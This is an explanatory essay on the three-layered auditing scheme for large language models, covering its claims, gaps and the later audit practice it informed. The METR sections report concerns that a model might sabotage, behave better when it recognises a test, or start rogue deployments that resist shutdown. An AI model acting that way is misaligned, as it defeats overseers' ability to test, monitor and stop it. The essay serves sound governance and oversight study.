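# Three-layered auditing of large language models: governance, model and application audits

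## The problem the paper addressed and the reasoning behind its proposal

Three-layered auditing is a scheme for checking large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, through a governance audit of the company that builds a model, a model audit of the model itself, and an application audit of the products that other people build on it. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues set out the scheme in *Auditing large language models* (2023), published in the journal *AI and Ethics*. Jakob Mökander, Hannah Rose Kirk and Luciano Floridi worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Jonas Schuett at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. Their central claim is that the three audits give real assurance only when each uses the others' findings.

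The paper has two public versions. The preprint of *Auditing Large Language Models* is dated 17 February 2023, the day the journal received the manuscript. The journal accepted a revised version on 18 April, and this version replaced the preprint online in June.

The project grew out of Mökander's doctorate at Oxford, which Floridi supervised. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, 2023) examines audits that compare an organisation's behaviour with predefined ethical principles. One chapter follows the drug company AstraZeneca, which also funded the doctorate, over twelve months as it prepared for and underwent such an audit. The language-model paper, which became a later chapter, addressed the problem that most existing audit procedures suited systems with a specific purpose in a predictable setting.

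### What earlier audits took for granted

Mökander and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, independent process of gathering and judging evidence about an entity's actions or properties and reporting the result to those concerned. Their definition is broad, since the entity may be a piece of software, a company, a process or some mixture. Other researchers use the word only for feeding a system different inputs and studying what comes out, which would rule out auditing a company's management. The four researchers have fairly modest hopes for auditing. They hope that regular and visible procedures will improve governance, that looking for risks during design will prevent some harm, and that an auditor who is independent of the company will judge it more objectively.

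Research on auditing AI began to grow rapidly around 2014. For most of the following decade, auditors examined a single tool, such as hiring software, a search engine or a program for reading medical scans, against the requirements of one field. New York City's Local Law 144 takes the same approach, requiring independent audits of automated tools that inform employment decisions. In these cases, the auditor knows what the tool is for, who will use it and which rules apply.

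An auditor knows much less about how a language model will be used. One company, the provider, trains the model on a vast body of text, mostly from the internet, to predict how a passage continues. Other companies and individuals, the downstream developers, then adapt it, sometimes with a small set of labelled examples and sometimes with instructions alone. The same model may be used to correct spelling, write code or help diagnose disease. The provider cannot list these uses in advance, so nobody can write the specification that an older kind of audit would test the model against. It is also unclear whether the provider or the developer should answer for a harm.

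In the preprint, Mökander and colleagues attribute the problem to four properties of language models. The models enable a very wide range of products. Some of their abilities appear only as they grow. They pick up regularities in language without needing a model of the real world (a contested description), which makes them hard to judge without seeing the training data. Outsiders often cannot access them because the provider offers only a restricted interface or has published nothing, and even with access, auditors may lack the computing power for deeper tests.

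The four researchers take their list of harms that audits should look for from Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who sorted the risks of language models into six areas: discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use such as fraud, harm from users trusting a human-sounding system too much, and the effects of automation and energy use. These risks were not remote, since ChatGPT had attracted more than 100 million users within two months of its launch. Calls for audits were already common. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that companies like his should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, but nobody had worked out how to conduct them.

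Mökander and colleagues based their proposal on three older traditions. IT auditors assess whether a company develops software and manages quality adequately. Model testing and verification, a branch of computer science, involves assessing the properties of a computational model. Product certification involves testing consumer goods for safety and legality before sale. The governance, model and application audits derive roughly one to one from these traditions, and the proposal is new mostly in combining them.

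### How the researchers arrived at three audits

Mökander and colleagues developed their proposal in five steps, which they describe in an appendix to the preprint. They first searched five academic databases for work on evaluating AI systems for qualities such as fairness, truthfulness and robustness, and followed citations to find procedures from private firms, governments and industry associations. This gave them 126 documents. From these they drew up a typology of how audits differ, and treated every combination as a possible kind of audit. They then compared what existing audits can do with the difficulties that language models pose, and derived a list of claims about what an adequate procedure must contain. Next they looked for the smallest set of audits that satisfied all the claims and was also practicable and worth its cost. Finally, they checked and refined the draft through more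 than 20 semi-structured interviews with researchers, professional auditors, developers at leading AI companies and policymakers.

They call designing such procedures "an art, not a science" and acknowledge that the steps overlapped in practice. The paper's argument is conceptual, and nobody audited a provider, a model or a product to produce it. They used the interviews to inform the design but did not treat them as data in their own right, so the paper includes no quotations from them and no tally of opinions.

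The three audits also don't seem to meet one of the conditions for choosing them. The appendix requires the chosen audits to be sufficient, together, to identify the full range of risks from language models, but the researchers concede in their discussion of limitations that the three audits miss some of the risks on Weidinger's list. Their example is automation, which may take work from translators and copywriters even when the technology functions as intended.

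### The seven claims

Everything else in the scheme hangs on the claims, so it is worth seeing how much weight each can bear.

Claim 1 distinguishes compliance audits, which compare a system or company with a fixed standard, from risk audits, in which the auditor asks open-ended questions about what might go wrong. Mökander and colleagues argue that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance for language models, for two reasons. First, standards for language models had yet to emerge. This was true in early 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, but it becomes less true with each new law. Second, rules written for one sector fit badly on a model that developers can adapt to any sector. This second reason does not depend on the date, and it is enough to support their cautious claim.

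Claim 2 is that external audits are necessary to *ensure* that models are ethical, legal and technically robust. External auditors are independent third parties, while internal auditors belong to the company and report to its board. Internal auditors have more access, but they may collude with the colleagues they are checking, and managers can ignore findings that threaten the business when no outsider holds them to account. Fierce competition and fast-growing capabilities make both problems worse. These are persuasive reasons not to rely on internal audits alone, but the claim as worded goes further than they do, and the researchers accept elsewhere in the paper that audits cannot ensure that a model is ethical in any universal sense. Privacy and intellectual property rights also prevent external auditors from seeing much of what they would need.

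That handicap leads to Claim 3, that audits of language models need active collaboration between provider and auditor. In a collaborative audit, the provider opens its records and contributes its expertise, and the aim is assurance. Adversarial audits differ in that outsiders test a system without privileged access, usually to expose harm.

This claim has the weakest support of the seven, and it is missing from the February preprint, which lists only six. In the journal version, Mökander and colleagues write that earlier research has shown collaborative audits to be the most effective, but they cite only Michael Power's 1997 book *The Audit Society*. That book is a largely critical study of how auditing spread through public life, and hardly a comparison of collaborative audits with adversarial ones. Their introduction also cites it for the idea that an auditor's independence makes for objectivity,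 which tends to count against collaboration. Their clearest example of a test that changed corporate behaviour was adversarial. Outside researchers found that commercial gender-classification systems were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and the companies quickly improved the systems after the findings were published.

A narrower version of Claim 3 would still hold. Auditors need access to read internal records or test an unreleased model, and evaluating a large model takes expertise and computing power that providers have in abundance. But access does not require collaboration, because a law could compel an unwilling company to open its files to auditors.

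Claim 4 is the best supported. A governance audit examines the organisation, including its development processes, its incentives and who is responsible for what, while a technology audit examines the system. Mökander and colleagues argue that language models need both, since some risks show up only in a particular product while others, such as those from how training data is sourced, are best dealt with earlier in development. This doesn't need a field trial to support it, because an auditor can't find out who at the company had the authority to delay a model's release just by querying the model, or what the model does just by reading the company's procedures.

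Having established that technology audits are necessary, the researchers argue in Claim 5 that existing methods will need significant changes. Those methods were developed for systems with one function in a well-defined context, such as improving the analysis of radiology images or detecting corporate fraud. The claim follows almost directly from what a general-purpose model is and is hard to dispute, but it is fairly uninformative on its own because it leaves open which changes would work. The researchers see no comparable problem with governance audits, where current best practice appears to carry over to companies that build language models.

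For Claim 6, Mökander and colleagues divide technology audits into three types. In a functionality audit, the auditor asks what a system is for. In a model audit, they examine how the system reaches its outputs. For older rule-based software, that means reading the source code, while for a language model it means asking how its makers designed it, what data they used and how it scores on standard tests. In an impact audit, the auditor studies the system's effects on people, groups and the environment. Before release, a language model has no settled purpose to check and no effects to observe, so Mökander and colleagues conclude that model audits will play a key role in finding a model's limits and telling others about them.

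This argument by elimination shows convincingly that governance and product audits leave a gap between them. Whether a model audit can fill it depends on whether testing a model with no particular use in mind reveals much about the products developers later build with it. The researchers identify construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure, as an unsolved problem for qualities like truthfulness. Claim 6 is therefore best read as a forecast. It is important to the proposal because the researchers describe the added model layer as their scheme's contribution to existing practice.

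The last claim, Claim 7, holds that language models need an element of continuous monitoring after deployment. Auditors can examine a system before deployment (ex ante) or after it (ex post), and after deployment they can take snapshots, once or at intervals, or watch continuously. Most AI audits in 2023 were snapshots. In the journal version, Mökander and colleagues give two reasons for the claim, that language models display emergent capabilities and that some keep learning from new data. Neither quite supports it. In the preprint, emergence refers to abilities that appear when developers scale a model up, so it concerns differences between larger and smaller models more than changes in one model over time. As for learning, they note that a model stops updating once its developer has frozen it. Later in the paper they observe that real environments differ from test environments in ways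 nobody foresees, and that systems and their surroundings change together over time. This is a better reason, and it makes the claim sound. The wording softened from continuous "auditing" in the preprint to continuous "monitoring" in the journal version. Software can do part of this monitoring by checking a product's outputs and raising an alert when they stray outside set limits.

Claim 4 is the reason for the governance audit, Claim 6 for the model audit, and Claim 7 for monitoring after release, which the researchers assign to the application audit. Claims 2 and 3 determine how auditors should proceed at every layer. A reader who rejects Claim 3 can therefore keep all three layers, and would only need another way to get auditors access to the provider.

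### Would auditing the products be enough?

An obvious objection is that auditors should check products rather than models, because only products reach the public. A model can't discriminate against job applicants, for example, until someone puts it to use. If they checked only products, auditors would also be working where purposes are definite and rules exist.

Mökander and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, since a supply chain can have checks at several stages. They grant that some risks can only be addressed in the product, and that many factors outside the provider's control determine whether a technology causes harm. But they argue that the provider should take proportionate precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms at the stages it does control. They find the same logic in the EU's proposed directive on liability for AI.

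The reply works and can be strengthened. A small firm that rents access to a model cannot inspect the training data, let alone correct it, and every product built on the model may inherit a flaw in those data. If only product auditors dealt with the problem, each would have to look for the same flaw separately, with less information than the provider has. But the reply supports only some check upstream of the products, and the researchers themselves use it only to argue for governance audits of providers. The argument for a separate model audit is in Claim 6.

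Mökander and colleagues also consider a more sceptical worry, that ethical standards are too contested for anyone to audit against. Different definitions of fairness exclude one another, and people disagree about what counts as hate speech or disinformation. In practice, developers also continually retrain and re-upload openly available models, so it is hard to say when an audit is due. They accept nearly all of this criticism, but answer that audits can reveal hidden choices and make them easier to defend in public, and that a limited tool may still usefully complement others. That seems fair, but it lowers the aim from assurance that a model is sound to a clearer record of the choices behind it.

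### What the proposal leaves out

The scheme covers what to audit, when, and by which criteria. Mökander and colleagues set aside who should carry out the audits and how to ensure that someone acts on the results, saying they had neither the space nor the capacity to design the institutions. They expected these to emerge gradually from negotiation among AI companies, policymakers and civil rights groups, and offered an early blueprint partly to provoke reactions. They later listed several options for who could do the auditing, from private firms to an international body, without picking one.

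The omission of what follows an audit is harder to dismiss because it weakens the argument for Claim 2. Part of the case for external auditors was that managers may ignore unwelcome findings when nobody outside the company holds them to account. But under the scheme, the full report of a governance audit goes to the provider's management and directors and usually stays unpublished, and the provider decides whether to act on it. Managers could ignore such a report from an external auditor about as easily as one from an internal auditor.

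## The three audits and how each feeds the others

### What each auditor does

The audits differ in how much access the auditor has. Mökander and colleagues borrow a scale of access levels from Adriano Koshiyama and colleagues. With black-box access, an auditor works from a system's outputs and public information. With mid-level access, the auditor can work directly with the model, change its parameters and read its training objectives. With white-box access, the auditor also has access to the company's records, training data and staff, and can find out how and why the company built the system.

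A governance audit needs white-box access. It has at least three tasks, according to the accepted manuscript of the 2023 paper. First, the auditor reviews whether the provider's quality management can catch risks specific to language models, since confirmation bias may stop in-house experts from noticing critical flaws. Second, the auditor creates an audit trail, a chronological record of the model's intended purpose, design choices, data and tests. Much of this record consists of model cards and datasheets, which are standardised descriptions of models and datasets. Third, the auditor maps who is responsible for what, so that someone is accountable if the system fails. These tasks require non-disclosure agreements, partly because the audit should include high-risk projects that the company does not want to discuss publicly.

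Besides the full report for management, the auditor can prepare extracts for law enforcers and downstream developers. Keeping the full report private is in tension with one benefit the researchers expect from governance audits, which is that publicising the results stops companies from covering up bad outcomes.

The model audit comes after initial training and before anyone adapts the model. It should show the provider what to redesign and developers what the model can't do. An auditor can examine the training data without any particular use in mind, but this is slow and expensive for large datasets. Alternatively, the auditor can test the model on many possible uses and weigh the results together, which the researchers expect to be more useful for judging performance. The auditor needs access to the model and its training data, but not to the company's internal processes.

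Since nobody can test everything, Mökander and colleagues give three criteria for choosing which traits of a model to test. A trait should be directly linked to a social or ethical risk, carry over predictably to products, and be something auditors can assess with existing methods. Their four examples are performance across tasks, robustness to unexpected prompts, information security and truthfulness. Information security means how hard it is to extract training data, such as people's names and social security numbers, from the model. One measure of it, called exposure, estimates how far a model has memorised rare sequences, and an auditor can calculate it only with both the model and the training data. The three criteria don't depend on the benchmarks (standard tests) that the paper recommended in 2023, such as SuperGLUE for performance and AdvGLUE for robustness, which are now mostly of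 historical interest.

An application audit combines a functionality audit with an impact audit. In the functionality audit, the auditor checks whether a product's purpose is lawful, ethical and consistent with the uses the provider intended for the model. The impact audit disregards that purpose. It starts before launch with reasoning about what could go wrong and trials in a sandbox, a controlled imitation of the real setting, and continues after launch as monitoring. If the impact is unacceptable, the developer must redesign the product or withdraw it. Black-box access is mostly enough, although some auditors also need the input data. The results should be public, at least in summary, because a public register gives companies a reason to correct problems and gives regulators information they can act on.

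*Auditing large language models: a three-layered approach* recommends making governance and model audits obligatory for every provider, but using application audits "more selectively". It doesn't give a rule for choosing which products should have an application audit.

### How findings pass between the audits

The model auditor's report on the model's limits goes to the application auditor, who checks whether the product's developer took those limits into account. Monitoring after launch produces logs of the product's outputs and effects, which the provider should use to redesign the model and revise its model card. The governance auditor checks that the provider has a procedure for using these logs. The governance audit also requires the provider to define intended and prohibited uses, which the functionality auditor needs in order to check the product against them.

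*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) extends the scheme to systems that produce images, audio and code. Its diagram of the loop also includes training datasets, impact reports and analyses of failures.

Different organisations may carry out the three audits because each requires different knowledge. Governance auditors need to understand corporate management, model auditors need to understand machine learning, and application auditors need to understand the field in which people use the product. Existing regulators could do some of the work, for example by adding application audits to the tests that medical devices already undergo. This is sensible, but organisations would then have to share their findings with each other, and some of the most useful findings will be in a confidential report.

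The model audit takes place before release and the logs exist only afterwards, so the logs can inform only the next version of the model. The loop therefore depends on the provider acting on what it learns, and the auditors can check only that the provider has a way of doing so.

### An invented example: a clinic's chatbot

Suppose that a model answers 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly. Fifty of the questions are medical, and the model gets only 30 of those right. Its overall score is 95 per cent, but it scores 60 per cent on medicine and about 97 per cent on everything else. Medical questions make up a twentieth of the test and account for two-fifths of the errors. A clinic then builds a chatbot on the model to advise patients on whether they need to see a doctor. (The model, the clinic and all the figures are invented.)

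A model auditor who breaks the results down by subject will find the weakness and report it. The governance auditor will ask whether anyone at the provider is responsible for breaking results down this way, who decides whether medical advice is an intended use, and how customers learn of known limits. The application auditor can compare the clinic's purpose with the model auditor's report and see the mismatch before running any tests. Trials with patients may then expose further problems, and monitoring after launch may reveal the chatbot telling someone with chest pain to rest.

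If nobody passes on the model auditor's report, the clinic knows only about the 95 per cent. If the clinic doesn't share its logs, it may repair its own chatbot, perhaps by referring certain symptoms to a nurse, but every other clinic that uses the model will face the same errors. The logs would contain patients' symptoms, so the clinic would have to remove identifying details before sharing them, which gives it a fairly strong incentive not to share them. If the provider's directors don't act on the governance report, there may still be nobody at the company responsible for passing on the model's limits or reading the logs.

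The example also suggests that Mökander and colleagues overstate their central claim, that the audits provide effective assurance only when coordinated. A competent application auditor could find the weakness without anyone else's report by asking the chatbot a few hundred medical questions. Coordination would help the auditor find it sooner and more cheaply, but it matters more for correcting the fault, because the clinic can't retrain the provider's model.

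An experiment shows why the application audit can't be left out. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which Kirk co-wrote, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios written by doctors and had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, which was worse than the people without them.

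The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the person's opening message left out necessary information. The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions did not predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20 per cent. Tests with simulated patients, played by another language model, also predicted the failures poorly.

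So even if the invented model had scored 95 per cent on the medical questions, the clinic would have learned little about how its patients would fare. The models in the experiment (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are much less capable than today's, and newer ones may be better at getting users to mention symptoms they left out. But the clinic would need a trial with real people to find out, and a sandbox with simulated users would not be an adequate substitute.

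### Which risks the audits cover

Mökander and colleagues match most of the six risk areas in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) to one or two of the audits.

| Risk area | Audit best placed to address it | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Application; a model audit can trace some causes to the training data | What counts as unjust varies between settings and countries |
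| Leaks of private information | Governance and model | Some correct guesses about users appear only in a product |
| Misinformation | Model | A good general score may not carry over to a specialised field |
| Malicious use | Governance, through licence terms and controls on access | An attacker needs only one weakness that the provider missed |
| Harm from trusting a human-sounding system | Application | Effects on users are hard to foresee before launch |
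| Automation and environmental harm | Application, for a product's environmental effects; none for automation | Lost work calls for political remedies |

The gap over automation conflicts with the researchers' claim that their chosen activities are "jointly sufficient to identify LLM-related risks". Distinguishing between identifying a harm and remedying it doesn't remove the conflict. An impact auditor could note that a translation product takes work from translators, even if no change to the model would solve the problem, but an auditor of one product can't measure what thousands of products together do to an occupation. The researchers are probably right that social and political reform is the better remedy, but this only explains why the audits leave the harm out and doesn't make them jointly sufficient.

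None of the audits seems to cover the energy used in training, either. The provider uses it before any product exists, and neither the three governance tasks nor the four model traits include it. An auditor could easily fix this by adding energy use to the audit trail. The rest of the sixth area is harder to cover. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which adapts a later version of Weidinger's list, calls this area "Environmental and Socioeconomic Harms", which suggests a wider range of economic effects than automation alone.

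A bigger gap comes from auditing only selected applications. The application audit is the main check for discrimination and misplaced trust, so a product that nobody selects may not be checked adequately for either. The provider also gets no audit logs from that product. At best, the three audits could be sufficient only for the selected products. Even for those, the accepted manuscript describes assessment before launch and monitoring afterwards as "not jointly sufficient", a phrase missing from the published article.

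### What a truthfulness score measures

The unsolved problem of construct validity mainly affects model audits. Mökander and colleagues illustrate it with truthfulness, which they define as the extent to which a model can distinguish the real world from possible worlds. They suggest that auditors measure truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a benchmark that gives a percentage score.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin et al., 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as whether water can be turned into wine. It tests whether models repeat falsehoods they have picked up from human writing, which is much narrower than testing whether they can tell the real world from possible ones. A model could avoid every popular myth and still invent a court case or a drug dose, and Mökander and colleagues accept that a strong score does not guarantee truthfulness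 in a specialised field.

The models might have scored low simply because the wording of the questions confused them. Lin and colleagues tested this by changing one to three words in each question to make a matched control, and by paraphrasing the questions. The results suggested that wording was not the main cause, although they could not rule out subtler weaknesses.

High scores have proved harder to interpret. The researcher Alex Turner pointed out that models could guess answers in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA by picking the odd one out. In response, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that gives each question one correct and one incorrect answer. Nearly all models did better on this version than on the old one, which suggests that they had not been relying on picking the odd one out.

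The pairs are also flawed because surface features of an answer help predict whether it is correct. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a simple statistical classifier six such features, including length, hedging and number of negations. Without seeing the questions, the classifier separated correct from incorrect answers 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Negation was the main clue. According to the paper's project page, 25 per cent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 per cent of the false ones.

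This is partly legitimate, since "no" is often the right reply to a question about a myth, and the result does not show that language models taking the test use the shortcut. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the problem, leaving 476 of the revised benchmark's 790, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2 per cent. The ranking of 14 language models stayed much the same (correlation of 0.915). TruthfulQA therefore seems safer for comparing models than for measuring how truthful any one model is, which is what an auditor has to report.

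*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two more checks from the social sciences. Different tests of the same quality should give similar results (convergent validity), and these should be distinguishable from the results of tests of other qualities (discriminant validity). TruthfulQA looks weak on the second check. *Safetywashing* (2024) raises the concern that truthfulness benchmarks may only track general capability, and Lin and colleagues agree that a TruthfulQA score depends on both background knowledge and a truthful disposition. A provider could therefore raise the score by training a more knowledgeable model that is no more inclined to tell the truth.

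Mökander and his co-authors answer such worries by arguing that courts settle disputes about truth without philosophers agreeing on what truth is, so auditors can also work with imperfect measures and improve them. That is reasonable, but someone has to do the improving. In their 2024 version of the scheme, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar drop truthfulness from their examples of traits to test and question what a robustness score of 7/10 would mean.

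These difficulties extend well beyond TruthfulQA. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. The review leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, though a model auditor would probably encounter those too.

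Their advice includes measuring the parts of a broad ability separately and reporting the uncertainty of each score. In the invented example, the model auditor would report the medical result separately, as 30 out of 50, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 46 to 72 per cent. That range is valid only if the 50 questions are a fair sample of what the clinic's patients will ask. The model auditor cannot know whether they are, because the model audit takes place before the chatbot exists.

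## What audits carried out in practice show

No provider appears to have gone through the three audits as one coordinated procedure. The evidence comes from work that resembles an audit at one of the three layers, and far more of it concerns models than companies.

### Outside assessment at the end of 2025

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveys how outsiders assessed the most capable AI systems and the companies that build them as of December 2025. Practice fell well short of that in other industries on all seven dimensions examined: reporting, access, rigour, standardisation, continuous monitoring, scope, and scale together with independence.

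Most evaluators had the same black-box access as an ordinary customer. They rarely, if ever, saw training data or even basic documentation of how a company had trained its model. The 2023 proposal requires a model auditor to have both the model and its training data, so most of what is now called a model audit would not meet that requirement.

Evaluators also had little time, seldom more than a few weeks and often only days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. Some providers updated a model during an evaluation, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were overloaded. Nearly all the assessments covered a system at a single point in time, and companies often changed their systems afterwards without having them reassessed. A published result may therefore describe a system that customers no longer use.

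Participation was voluntary, and companies and evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. The reports that companies published alongside new models sometimes left out the evaluators' names. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on this kind of safety evaluation.

The evaluators focused on what models can do and, increasingly, on how they tend to behave. Brundage and colleagues knew of no established precedent for outsiders assessing an AI company's risk culture or internal processes. The closest equivalent was conventional security certification, which some leading developers obtain. Like the governance audit, it developed from IT auditing, but it covers ordinary information security much better than AI-specific risks.

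The survey didn't count audits. Where published sources were missing, its authors relied on their own experience, and several of them work for organisations that evaluate models and would benefit from more auditing. But Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) came to much the same view in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, finding little evidence that outside assurance covered company-wide governance or compliance with companies' own safety frameworks.

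Gomez and colleagues also judged that findings about models go out of date fastest and cost most to obtain, while findings about governance last longest and cost least. They did not measure this, but if they are right, outsiders have put most of their effort into model audits, which need repeating most often. One likely reason is that a company can let someone query a model without showing them anything else. A governance audit may need less specialised labour, but it requires the company to open its records.

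### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The best-documented attempts to go further come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and the AI company Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the unredacted text, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, sample data from tests, and interviews with key employees. The reviewers also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. They agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk was very low.

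METR repeated the exercise for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic shared its draft report on 11 February 2026, including five passages that it withheld from the public, and METR followed up on more than two dozen points. METR again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it had two major objections to the reasoning.

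One concern was that the model might behave better when it recognises a test, which would make reassuring test results less reliable. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, and suspected there might be more. The other concern was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Three first answered that the model could probably be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and two that this was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and the risk report said that none of the 16 believed the model could become such a replacement within three months. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on the five employees.

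Nobody could have learned this by testing the model, which supports the argument that auditors must examine organisations as well as technology. Anthropic had already published the original answers, so the comparison didn't require privileged access, but the public lacked someone with the time and expertise to make it.

The reviews also give Claim 3, on collaboration, some of the support it lacked in 2023. Anthropic revised its report on Opus 4.6 in response to METR's comments, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. An adversarial auditor with no access to the draft could only have criticised the report after it was published.

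These reviews fall between a model audit and a governance audit. METR assessed the company's argument about its model, including the safeguards around it, and drew on its own earlier measurements of the model's abilities. It didn't try to map who was responsible for what at Anthropic. The review also came later than a model audit would in the 2023 scheme, because Opus 4.6 was already public. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not been in use for weeks without a major incident. A review that depends on this kind of evidence can't help anyone decide whether to release the model.

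### How far outsiders have examined a whole company

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and information on how its staff used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down.

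METR argues in its *Progress Report* (2026) that repeating such company assessments periodically is much more promising for risks of this kind than assessing one model when it goes public. This is a sensible departure from the three-layer scheme, because a company may use its most capable model internally well before releasing it.

METR carried out its deepest assessment so far at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for over eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as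 3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Outsiders have therefore seen much of what happens inside AI companies, but only to answer narrow questions. METR studied rogue agents at four companies and the automation of research at one. A full governance audit would also cover how a company sources its training data, how it tells developers about a model's limits, and who is responsible for failures such as discrimination or leaks of private information. No published outside audit appears to have covered all of this at any leading AI company.

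Some researchers doubt that "audit" is the right word yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Brundage and colleagues likewise observed that many company claims were too vague to verify. This objection is strong against compliance audits but weaker against open-ended risk audits, and METR's reviews are mostly of the second type. But a risk audit's conclusion depends heavily on the auditor's judgement, so readers need to see the evidence for that conclusion.

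### New York's law on hiring tools

Only the application layer has a law that has been in force long enough for researchers to study compliance. New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. These tools typically rank applications or score assessments, and most are not language models, so the law offers better evidence about incentives and enforcement than about how to test a chatbot.

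The auditor's main calculation is an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 40 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 doesn't require a minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a low one can still comply.

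Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 per cent). The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because employers have considerable discretion to decide whether their tools fall within its definition. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or has no tool to audit. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may well be fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

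A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 suggests that some employers were breaking the law. The city department that enforces the law had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints and had received two in two years. When the auditors placed test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, three-quarters were not routed correctly.

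For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. They reported that auditors struggled to get data and that people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

In New York the employer in effect decides which tools get an application audit, a choice that Mökander and colleagues left open. This seems to be about the worst arrangement available, since employers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to leave themselves out. The law also gives some reason to doubt that public results will by themselves push companies to correct problems, because that can happen only if companies publish the results and someone notices when they don't.

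### Who should audit, and can they be independent?

Mökander and colleagues describe five institutional arrangements for auditing. Private firms could audit the models, with the provider choosing and paying them, as companies do with accountants. A government agency could do it, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. An industry body could do it, funded by fees from its members, or non-profit organisations could, funded by grants and donations. The last option is an international organisation funded by its member states, like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

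Private auditing firms have to keep up with the technology to win business, but they also need to stay on good terms with their clients, which creates a risk of collusion. A government agency could be more uniform and independent, but it might delay useful products, and other countries might not accept its verdicts. With an industry body, no single company pays for its own audit, but the members may still share an interest in leniency. Non-profits depend on donors rather than client fees. An international organisation might have the widest legitimacy, but rival governments would first have to agree to let its inspectors in.

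Most of the worry about auditors' independence concerns money. Before Enron collapsed, the energy company was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding for AI audits, including insurers, an industry levy and a pool run by a regulator. They found little evidence on how well these work and didn't recommend any.

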